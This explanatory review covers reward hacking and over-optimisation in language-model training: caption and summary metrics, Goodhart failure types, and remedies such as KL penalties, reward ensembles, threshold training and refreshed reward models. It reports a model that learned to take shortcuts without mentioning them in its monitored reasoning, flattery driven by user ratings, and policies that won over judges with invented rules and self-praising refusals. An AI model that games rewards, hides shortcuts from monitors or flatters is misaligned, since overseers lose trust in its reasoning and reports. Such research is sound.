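The 61% refers to vocabulary, so it does not mean that the model took, or even openly discussed, 61% fewer shortcuts. The percentages for unmentioned shortcuts are shares of all shortcuts taken, so they do not measure how often the model took shortcuts.

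Combining the figures gives a rough idea of the change. Assume that the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the features associated with them. For every 100 shortcuts at the start of training, there would then be:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

On this assumption, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common, while openly mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. Even if the total had stayed at 100, the mentioned ones would have fallen by 28%, still far less than 61%. The model may have used fewer telltale terms each time it discussed a shortcut, or written less about shortcuts it considered but did not take. A developer tracking only the vocabulary would have seen a large improvement, although the model was probably taking more shortcuts than before.

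Google compared this run with a similar one from after it had stopped making the model's reasoning visible, which presumably means that the reward could no longer depend on it. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end of training as at the start. This is reasonable evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions, and OpenAI's account of GPT-4o includes no such comparison. But the comparison covers only what the model wrote about shortcuts. The 26% rise in the associated features could have happened without the penalty, because reinforcement learning can also encourage shortcuts by rewarding the results they produce.

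The effect may also vary between models. Cheng points out that Gemini models generally do better than OpenAI's on CoTControl, a benchmark of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. Models with less of this control might keep mentioning their shortcuts under the same pressure, but Google reports figures only for its own model.

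## Why a rising score lowers other measures

In most of the cases so far, training raised the reward while the text lost a quality that the reward did not measure. The table compares the cases.

| Reward | What the reward left out | What the text turned into | What fell | What held or rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE, image captions | Grammar, repetition | Repeated phrases up to the length limit | Older COCO metrics | Not reported |
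| METEOR, captions and stories | Most phrase structure | Strings of common words (stories) | CIDEr, BLEU, ROUGE-L | METEOR only |
| CIDEr without the end token | Whether the sentence ends | Endings such as "with a" | CIDEr after deleting the fragments | CIDEr as usually computed |
| CIDEr, audio captions | Most of the cost of a wrong stock phrase | "In the background" after unfinished sentences | None | All seven metrics |
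| CLIP-S, image captions | Grammar, length | Repetition, strings of unrelated nouns | CIDEr, BLEU-4, ROUGE-L | Retrieval by CLIP; SPICE in one run |
| UMIC and similar learned metrics | Repeated phrases | Phrases looped with "and" or "with" | CIDEr, BLEU, ROUGE-L | METEOR, nearly, in most runs |
| Questions answered from the caption | Style, errors that no question covers | Long lists with invented details | A judge's preference, in one laboratory | Question answering, coverage |
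| ROUGE-L, news summaries | Sentence boundaries | Stray words at the end | Readability, relevance | ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 |
| Learned reward model, Reddit summaries | Faults rare in its training data | Text far from the starting model's | Human preference, after a rise | Predicted preference |
| Citations, jargon and length, legal answers | Whether there is an answer | Long text without an answer | Accuracy, share of questions answered | Citations, jargon |
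| User ratings, ChatGPT | Users' longer-term interests | Flattery | Not measured | A/B test results |
| Pressure on written reasoning | Shortcuts the model does not mention | Silent shortcuts | Share of shortcuts mentioned | Features associated with shortcuts |

A metric usually fell if it depended on something the reward left out. Metrics that left out the same thing stayed level or rose, as METEOR and SPICE did in some of the CLIP-S runs, so the number of falling metrics is a poor guide to the damage. The evidence in the SPICE row is weak. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016) say in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, another version of their paper, that the captions did badly on the older metrics, but they give no figures.

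### Equal scores for unequal texts

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues trace the problem to compression. A reward reduces a text with many qualities to one number, so very different texts can get the same score. Under SPICE, for example, a repetitive caption can score the same as a concise one.

Other measures suffer when a worse text scores slightly higher than a better one, for instance because it contains one more guess at an object. Ties alone would do little damage. Training makes any sampled text that beats the baseline more probable, including its faults. Faulty text is also often the easiest way to raise the score, since a captioner can repeat a phrase without recognising anything more in the picture. Wahi describes a similar shortcut in a system that revised its own prompt. A new prompt that used vocabulary a judge favoured raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%,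 while the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse which texts gain probability in a simplified model with a single prompt. If the texts share no features, the logit of a text y (the number that the model converts into a probability) changes at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

A text's probability therefore rises fastest if the model already produces it often and it scores above average. This fits the audio captioner, which already used "in the background" fairly often before reinforcement learning made the phrase routine.

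### How much fluency a KL penalty preserves

Suppose training found the policy that exactly maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. That policy would be

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

where π_ref is the starting model. For two texts g and f, this means

π*(g)/π*(f) = π_ref(g)/π_ref(f) × exp((r(g) − r(f))/β)

Two captions with the same reward keep their original odds relative to each other. The penalty therefore preserves fluency when fluent and less fluent captions receive the same reward, but fluency can still fall when the less fluent captions receive enough extra reward relative to β.

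If a garbled caption starts 100,000 times less likely than a fluent one but scores 0.1 higher, the two become equally likely when exp(0.1/β) = 100,000. That gives β = 0.1/ln 100,000, or about 0.0087.

| β | Odds of the garbled caption against the fluent one |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 1 to 100,000 |
| 0.02 | 1 to 674 |
| 0.01 | 1 to 4.5 |
| 0.0087 | About even |
| 0.005 | 4,850 to 1 |

A modest change in β can thus turn a rare fault into the usual output. There are also many more ways to garble a caption than to write it well. If 1,000 garbled captions each have these starting odds and this score, together they become more likely than the fluent one at a β of about 0.022. The right β depends on the reward's scale, because multiplying all rewards by 100 has the same effect as dividing β by 100.

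SCST corresponds to a β of zero, so its optimum contains only the highest-scoring texts, however unlikely they were at the start.

The formula gives the end point of training, which may take a long time to reach. Shang and colleagues prove for their simplified model that wrong rewards for sufficiently improbable texts barely affect a training run of limited length. Yet captioning models learned to write garbled text within a few epochs. They probably learned it one word at a time. Five odd words, each ten times less likely than a normal continuation, together account for the factor of 100,000. Training can make the first odd word common, then the second, so the starting model never has to produce the complete garbled caption.

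### When another measure starts to fall

Let m be any other measure of a text, such as readability. Optimising harder means lowering β, or raising 1/β. Differentiating the average of m under π* with respect to 1/β gives

rate of change of average m = covariance of m and r

where the covariance is over the texts that the policy writes at that point. The other measure rises as long as it is positively correlated with the reward among those texts, and falls once the correlation turns negative. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, derive the same condition for a softened form of best-of-n sampling, where the true reward peaks when its covariance with the proxy is zero.

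A metric's agreement with human ratings on existing captions was a poor guide to how well it would work as a reward, partly because training depends on how the two correlate on the captions the model is currently writing. In the Reddit summaries, the correlation between reward and human ratings eventually turned negative.

Khalaf and colleagues describe four possible curves, which depend on how true quality changes with the proxy score at the two ends of the scale:

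| Quality among the lowest-scoring texts | Quality among the highest-scoring texts | Effect of more optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with the score | Rises with the score | Improvement throughout |
| Rises with the score | Falls with the score | Improvement, then decline |
| Falls with the score | Rises with the score | Decline, then improvement |
| Falls with the score | Falls with the score | Decline throughout |

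They state that the curve changes direction at most once for any bounded true reward, but this also requires true quality to change direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Suppose a text is good if its proxy score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and worthless otherwise. Best-of-n sampling then picks a good text 40% of the time for n = 1, 61% for n = 3, 5% for n = 50 and 63% for n = 1,000, so the curve changes direction twice.

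The Reddit summaries improved and then declined. The legal model's accuracy fell at each early checkpoint, which looks more like decline throughout. It is unclear which pattern the CLIP-S experiments followed, because the published scores cover only finished models.

### Accuracy among the best outputs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a reward's errors matter most among the best outputs. They assume that the quality of the starting model's texts is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the proxy gives out the same range of scores, possibly to the wrong texts. Applying their formula to two faulty proxies gives these averages for true quality, which starts at 0.5:

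| β | Correct proxy | Order reversed in the worse half | Order reversed in the better half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

Errors in the better half of texts produce the familiar rise and fall in true reward, while errors in the worse half soon stop mattering because the trained policy hardly ever writes such texts. An experiment by Khalaf and colleagues supports this argument, using a proxy that was correct except among the top 5% of 60,000 responses, where they reversed its relationship with true quality. From about 50 samples onwards, a version of best-of-n tuned to rely less on the top scores achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

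In Zhang and colleagues' theory, the proxy score depends only on true quality, so the theory can't represent the captioning metrics that give a readable and an unreadable caption the same score. But its conclusion matches the results for the learned captioning metrics. Optimising the three that most often ranked flawed captions above human ones also lowered CIDEr the most.

Average quality in the table never drops below its starting value, even with the better half reversed. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a result as reward hacking only if the optimised policy has a lower true reward than the policy it started from. The summariser trained on ROUGE-L alone meets this definition if readability is the true reward. A model whose true reward has passed its peak but is still above its starting value is over-optimised but does not meet this definition.

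### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure, which often occur together.

Regressional failure comes from random error in the proxy. If the error is normally distributed, quality lags behind the score but does not fall. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are more common than equally large differences in quality, a higher score can go with lower quality among the top-scoring texts.

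Extremal failure occurs when optimisation reaches texts for which the relationship between proxy and quality no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between the first two kinds of failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate. Most of the captioning cases fit this pattern. SPICE worked on well-formed captions, and UMIC had learned from captions without looped phrases, but training then produced text of a different kind.

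Causal failure occurs when a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length, since lengthening an answer does not make it informative. The legal reward has the same flaw, because good legal writing often contains citations and jargon, and a model can add both without answering the question.

Adversarial failure involves an agent with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant include cobra effects in this category, where an incentive leads the agent to change something that used to be constant. Repetition in captions fits that description because human captions contain almost none, but a captioning model can produce it without any intentions. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak for adversarial strategies and warned that their fitted curves might fail for stronger models. The policies that later got high scores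 from model judges by using invented rules and notes praising their own refusals come closer to adversarial failure, although ordinary reinforcement could also produce such tricks.

### Whether any proxy is safe

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward unhackable if no change of policy can raise its expected value while lowering the expected true reward. In one example, a robot cleans some of the rooms in a house whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. A reward for cleaning only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but a reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. In this example, the reward can safely omit rooms as long as they are together worth no more than any single room it includes. By the same reasoning, a caption reward that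 omits grammar is risky, because readers need a readable sentence more than they need mention of one more object.

For a model that can write any mixture of texts, the requirement is much stricter. Consider three captions:

| Caption | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Plain | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Garbled | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The proxy ranks the detailed, plain and garbled captions correctly. But a policy that writes the detailed caption half the time and the garbled one the other half averages 0.5 on both rewards. If it switches to always writing the plain caption, the proxy rises to 0.6 and the true reward falls to 0.3. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all possible policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it orders every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. But for any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, there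 is always a non-constant unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward.

Almost every practical reward is hackable by this definition, including those that worked well. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause hacking.

Shang and colleagues show that some errors in reward scores are harmless and others are useful. Unless a text is among the best, a wrong score below the policy's average reward usually does no harm, because the text will lose probability anyway. A score that is too low can help. Suppose the correct rewards are 1 for the best text, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for all others. If the mediocre text starts out much more common than the best one, the policy first concentrates on the mediocre text and training stalls there. Scoring the mediocre text at −1 instead lets the best text gain probability directly.

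The same effect appeared in a small Qwen model trained to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier at the start, giving half credit for following either one could lead the model to learn only the easier one. Rewarding the model only when it followed both could teach it both.

The theory is less successful at predicting which reward model will work best. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each and adjusted the usual accuracy score to exclude errors that should be harmless. The adjusted score usually predicted the gain in true reward better than the usual score did, but its rank correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4.

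### Why CIDEr raised the other metrics

Rennie and colleagues found that training on CIDEr also raised BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and METEOR. *Context-Aware Visual Policy Network for Fine-Grained Image Captioning* (2019) reports a similar pattern with another captioning model. Each metric was generally highest in the model trained on it, but training on CIDEr or SPIDEr gave the best results overall.

Some of this is overlap between metrics that depend on word order. But SPICE, which largely ignores word order, also rose when Moratelli and colleagues trained on CIDEr. Retrieval, which depends on details that the references often omit, fell slightly in Cho and colleagues' run. CIDEr training therefore seems to have improved the captions in qualities that the references have, and in little else. Human references contain grammatical phrases, so among the captions that a COCO model is likely to generate,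 those with higher CIDEr scores also tend to read well.

This depended on the model as well as on CIDEr. A model trained on COCO captions would almost never write the kind of nonsense string that the metric overrates, so that error had little chance to affect training. Sentence fragments and padding were much closer to what the model already wrote, and they became more common once a missing end token or longer references raised their scores.

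The same reasoning explains why rewarding recall in video captions also raised precision. A claim counted towards recall only if the video supported it, so the captioner could not earn the reward by inventing events.

### Other reasons for a falling metric

When a metric compares text with references that omit details, the score can fall even though the text has improved. In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, the captioner trained on CLIP-S plus grammar scored 54 CIDEr points below the one trained on CIDEr, but raters preferred its descriptions of the background in 53.9% of judgements, against 25.4% for the CIDEr-trained model. However, missing reference details can't explain looped phrases or unfinished sentences.

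Unstable training can also lower metrics. Liu and colleagues got poor results on CIDEr and SPICE with MIXER, an earlier method that gradually replaces imitation with reinforcement. They found it very sensitive to the schedule, the learning rate and other settings. Rennie and colleagues reached a CIDEr of 104.9 with MIXER, almost as high as with SCST, so the metric itself did not cause the poor CIDEr result. The reward helps to distinguish instability from over-optimisation, because unstable training often fails to raise it, whereas over-optimisation raises it while the text gets worse. Nobody published the reward for the SPICE-trained captioner, but the same algorithm worked with other metrics, so instability is an unlikely cause.

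A third possibility is a real conflict between two good qualities. A longer caption can include more detail but takes longer to read, and a more cautious one makes fewer mistakes but covers less. In such cases one measure has to fall for the other to rise, and the developer has to choose between them. If another model scores as high on the reward and better on the other measures, the loss was unnecessary. In *L-CLIPScore*, adding a reference-based term to the captioners' reward recovered about half of the lost CIDEr and barely lowered similarity, so that part of the loss was almost entirely unnecessary. With CLIP-S plus grammar, similarity fell more noticeably, and some of that loss may reflect a real trade-off.

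## Remedies compared

SPIDEr, the grammar reward and the retrained caption metrics each fixed a specific fault. More general remedies do not require the developer to know the fault in advance, but they depend on other assumptions.

| Remedy | What it assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Good texts are close to what the starting model writes | Slower learning; useful changes also cost reward |
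| Early stopping | Someone can measure true quality during training | Repeated ratings |
| A threshold for each reward term | Each term is reliable up to a known point | Extra runs to find those points |
| Ensemble of reward models | The models make different mistakes | Several models to train and run |
| Bounded or reshaped reward | The developer knows which excess to limit | Little computation, but a risk of new loopholes |
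| Refreshed reward model | The updates correct the errors that training exploits | Retraining, usually with new labels |

### The KL penalty

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty was no better than stopping early, but this may not hold in every setting. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given distance from the starting model, though training may need more steps to reach that distance.

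Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with open models. In some runs they deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons, because human labellers disagree about that often. With a single reward model and these noisy labels, a penalty of β = 0.2 eliminated over-optimisation but significantly lowered the final gold score. They compared policies after 3,000 training steps, so the result does not show how the penalised policy compares with an unpenalised one stopped at its peak.

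Since 2025, the penalty has become less common on tasks where a program can check the answer. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large reasoning runs that succeeded without it, and calls it a last-resort hedge that limits the damage from a faulty reward without fixing the reward. But in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without a penalty, and a β of only 0.0001 prevented this. A β that small barely limits how far the policy can move, so the penalty probably helped by steadying the updates.

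Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose replacing the penalty. They argue that reward hacking often means that the policy has found a narrow peak in the reward, such as a wrong answer whose formatting confuses a judge. Their method maximises

expected reward − γ × ‖∇J‖²

where J is the expected reward and γ sets the strength of the correction. The gradient ∇J is long where a small change in the parameters changes the reward sharply, so the extra term steers training towards flatter regions. Estimating its effect takes a second gradient calculation at slightly shifted parameters.

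Gradient regularisation worked better than a KL penalty, whether the rewards came from reward models, rule-based maths checks or model judges. In one experiment, a small Qwen model learned maths from a judge that had the correct answers. Without regularisation, the model's true reward collapsed just as the gradient grew, and adding regularisation prevented the collapse. The supporting theory covers continuous actions rather than words, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it does not rule out flat regions where the reward is wrong. A general preference for long answers could create such a region.

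### Why fixed weights are fragile

When a reward is a weighted sum, a gain in one term can offset a loss in another. The best weights also depend on how long training lasts, because a term keeps its weight after it has stopped being a useful guide. Stopping training early is a poor solution, since one term may stop being useful while another is still useful. BalCapRL's separate normalisation does not solve this, because it always rewards an increase in a term.

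In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) looked for the point at which each reward term stops helping. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations from the DailyDialog collection. One reward term was the METEOR score of the model's line against the human-written one. The other was an intent score, which is 1 if a classifier assigns both lines to the same category, such as "question" or "inform", and 0 otherwise.

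They used an evaluation score, the average of six other automatic metrics, as a stand-in for true quality. Three of the metrics measure word overlap with the human-written line (two versions of BLEU, and ROUGE-2), and three measure the diversity and length of the output. When they trained on METEOR alone or intent alone, without a KL penalty, the evaluation score rose and then fell. They use the term "proxy point" for the reward value at which the evaluation score peaked.

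To find the best combination of the two rewards, METEOR and intent, the researchers plotted the evaluation score against both, fitted a smooth surface to the data and took its highest point. This point differed from the pair of proxy points found separately. The rewards are correlated, and the value at which METEOR stops helping depends on the level of intent. Although no training run had reached the fitted peak, using its coordinates as targets gave better results than using the two separate proxy points.

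### Training up to a threshold

The most successful version of the method reverses the usual roles. It treats closeness to the starting model as the thing to maximise, and the rewards as targets to hit:

1. Set a threshold for each reward. The main experiments used 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.
2. Sample responses and compute three advantages for them: one for METEOR, one for intent and one for staying close to the starting model.
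3. Combine the advantages with the current weights w₁ and w₂, and update the policy with PPO:

   A = (2 − w₁ − w₂) × A(closeness) + w₁ × A(METEOR) + w₂ × A(intent)

4. Raise the weight of any reward whose average is below its threshold, and lower the weight of any reward above it.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The weights can range from −1 to 1. Suppose METEOR has a weight of 0.8 because it is still too low, and intent has a weight of −0.3 because it has overshot. Closeness then gets a weight of 1.5, and training pushes intent back down. In a variant that requires each reward only to reach its threshold, the weights cannot become negative. Intent drifted past its threshold in that variant, which may explain why the variant ended slightly behind.

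Both versions beat ordinary PPO with fixed weights, even though Moskovitz and colleagues had used ten runs to tune those weights, the same number they used to find the thresholds. The version with exact targets also held up better when training lasted three times as long. Lowering the thresholds by 10% made the evaluation score rise faster at first but level off sooner, while raising them by 10% led to over-optimisation. A third variant, which maximised the rewards but capped them at their thresholds, did worse, apparently because its weights oscillated.

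Finding the thresholds took ten runs of 128,000 steps, and the whole procedure used about 1.4 million steps. A shorter version searches for the thresholds within one run of 256,000 steps. It trains to one pair of thresholds, measures the evaluation score, and uses Nelder–Mead, a standard search algorithm, to propose the next pair. This also did well, but the range of achievable thresholds was narrow, so the initial guesses may already have included a good pair.

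The evaluation score is the weakest part of the experiment. Moskovitz and colleagues chose its components so that it would peak and then fall under both rewards, and they say they did not intend it to model human preferences. The experiment therefore shows that the method can stop at a known peak, but not that readers would prefer the dialogue. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* later adapted the method to a single learned reward model by setting the threshold where a gold model's score peaks, which still requires a better measure of quality than the learned reward.

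### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble needs no such judge during training. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus λ times the variance.

An invented example shows how the rules differ. Five reward models score two answers, and λ is 0.5:

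| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − λ × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Exploits one model | 4.0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.22 |

The mean favours the bad answer because one model greatly overrates it. The other two rules favour the sound one.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the minimum and the variance rule showed no over-optimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. Final gold scores were about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. Under PPO, the ensembles alone reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a β of 0.01 eliminated it without a notable loss in the gold score. A single reward model needed a β 20 times as large.

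Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes and made five reward models from each. On existing pairs of Reddit summaries, the 25 reward models of the largest size had almost the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each ranked 16 summaries, their top-ranked summaries differed more than half the time.

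Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles whose members shared one run. In best-of-n sampling on Reddit summaries, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above the starting model's 90% of the time with separate pretraining runs, 87.3% with a shared run and 85.3% with a single reward model. Separate runs require much more compute, because pretraining takes far more than fine-tuning. Coste and colleagues used ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run.

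Even the diverse ensembles failed where all members made the same mistake. The share of assistant answers in list format rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly half. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. Summaries from models trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, an easy way to avoid errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models trained on the same preferences extrapolate in the same direction when the text differs greatly from those data.

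A little algebra shows the limit. If each reward model's error consists of a shared part b and an independent part with variance s², the mean of k models has an expected squared error of

b² + s²/k

Adding models to the ensemble shrinks only the second term. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that, as the ensemble grows, the trained policy converges to the one that is best for the average reward. That is the right policy only if the average is unbiased.

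### Bounded and reshaped rewards

A developer can also change how much a high score is worth. In *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences*, the reward model's output always lies between 0 and 1, so no caption can gain an enormous advantage. Early runs still produced overlong captions, so the researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward of any caption longer than 13 words:

penalty = α × (1 − 13/L) × (L − 13)

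where L is the caption's length in words. With the α of 0.4 that they used on public data, a 15-word caption loses about 0.11 and a 20-word caption loses 0.98. Because the reward is bounded, a 20-word caption can hardly ever recover that loss.

Bounding the reward alone does not change which text scores highest, so it makes no difference to best-of-n sampling. It helps more when combined with a KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can shift the odds between two texts by a factor of at most exp(1/β), where β is the penalty's coefficient. With β = 0.1 the limit is about 22,000, so a garbled caption that starts 100,000 times less likely than a fluent one would remain less likely.

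Human listeners compared the new audio captions with the original captioner's. On the researchers' own recordings, they preferred the new captions in 53% of ordinary cases and 59% of difficult ones, excluding ties. The reward model scored the new captions higher in 65% and 70%, so it overstated the improvement. On ordinary recordings from a public collection, its scores still slightly favoured the new captions, but listeners slightly preferred the old ones. The researchers report no comparison with a run without the length penalty, so how much the penalty contributed to the improvement is unknown.

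Reshaping the reward can also create a new fault. In the visual-spatial experiment, the model sometimes left its reasoning section empty and gave only an answer. After the researchers added a reward for length, some responses contained extra pairs of empty reasoning and answer tags.

### Refreshing the reward model

Another approach is to keep correcting the reward model as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues' formula predicted a gain proportional to the logarithm of the number of rounds, so each round should help less than the one before. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this approach over four rounds. In each round, the current policy generated new answers to 1,000 instructions, a gold model labelled them, and a new reward model learned from the labels.

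Over-optimisation decreased from round to round but never disappeared, and for most versions the gains diminished after the third round. Training each reward model on the labels from every round up to that point worked far better than the alternatives. Restarting the policy from the original imitation model each round was safest, because policies that continued from an over-optimised one often failed to recover.

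*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) updates the reward model at every training step without new human labels. It illustrates over-optimisation with a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy apologised more and more, and training collapsed.

R2M gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal vectors the policy computes while processing a text. After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and trains the reward model to widen the gap between their scores. It updates only the scoring layer and the part that reads the hidden states, which keeps the amount of computation low.

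With GRPO and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, R2M raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 29.5% to 35.6%. On Reddit summaries, the win rate as judged by GPT-4 rose from 75.2% to 81.0%. Updating the scoring layer without the hidden states gave 32.0% on AlpacaEval 2 but only 67.0% on the summaries, below the 75.2% achieved with the reward model left unchanged.

These gains are substantial, but the labels come from the reward model's own ranking. If it ranks an apology first, the next update strengthens that preference unless the hidden states contain a signal that corrects it. Huang and colleagues show that the hidden states of hacked and normal answers differ, but they do not report whether R2M would have corrected the apologising policy.

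Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, used feedback from an outside expert instead. Claude Opus 4.1, standing in for a human expert, read short stories by Qwen3-8B and gave each one a detailed critique and a score. Ye and Benton trained a reward model of the same size as the policy on these assessments and updated it with further rounds of feedback during training.

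What the reward model was trained to predict made a large difference. A model trained to predict only the expert's score agreed with the expert again after each refresh, but every time the policy began to over-optimise it within 200 steps. A model trained on the same amount of data to reproduce the expert's whole critique remained useful for much longer. Policies trained on it gained as much as a policy trained directly on the expert's scores, with a third of the expert assessments. Lighter versions kept about 80% of the gain with up to 20 times fewer assessments.

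This fits the finding by Liu, Yu and colleagues that reasoning judges worked well once they had learned to imitate the gold model's reasoning. A critique includes the expert's reasons, which may still apply when the stories change. With only a score, the reward model has to infer what the expert liked. Adding the expert's guidance to the reward model's prompt, instead of retraining the model, recovered at most 35% of the gain.

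Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. The expert was also an imperfect standard. Training directly on its scores for long enough made the outputs lose their variety, so the researchers had to stop those runs early by hand.

### Stopping rules and held-out measures

All of these methods need a way to tell whether the text is really improving. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends human judgements not used in training, along with adversarial prompts and safety tests. A held-out measure is useful only if its errors differ from the reward's. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and again with Google's PaLM 2, which had not been trained on those data. The evaluation with PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking.

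Ye and Benton used their expert to decide when to stop training in the versions that relied on prompts. After every 50 training steps, the expert assessed about 100 new outputs. If the average score had fallen by a standard deviation or more, training stopped and the reward model got a new prompt. They stopped promptly because they found over-optimisation hard to reverse. Most of the expert's assessments in these runs went to these checks and to choosing between prompts, rather than to teaching.

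Some warning signs of over-optimisation do not require new ratings. *InfoRM* (2024) derives an indicator from the reward model's internal representation, and Ackermann and colleagues' gradient norm could serve a similar purpose. However, neither measures the quality of the text directly.

A held-out measure is no longer fully held out once it guides decisions. Choosing the best of ten checkpoints (saved versions of the model) is a form of best-of-n sampling, so the winner's score is partly luck. If all ten are equally good and the measurement error has a standard deviation of s, the winner will appear better than it is by about 1.5s. In the story experiment, the expert's scores for the same story varied by 4 to 5 points out of 100. Averaging over 100 stories reduces that noise to about 0.45, so the winner's score would be about 0.7 points too high. This is negligible compared with the 39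 points that direct training on the expert gained.

Systematic errors are more serious, because averaging more ratings does not remove them. If the measure overrates long stories, each choice of checkpoint, weight or threshold favours longer ones. Selecting among ten checkpoints applies far less pressure than thousands of training steps, but the pressure accumulates over many decisions. Moskovitz and colleagues automated such selection with a threshold search and judged the result by the same evaluation score that had guided the search. Ye and Benton went further and reused the assessments from their stopping checks to update the reward model's prompt.

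A fair final test needs a measure that has influenced neither the training nor the choice of model. Setting aside some prompts and raters until the end protects against scores that were high by chance, but not against a bias that those raters share with the earlier ones. The final test should therefore also measure quality in a different way, such as by asking people to carry out a task with the text instead of rating it.
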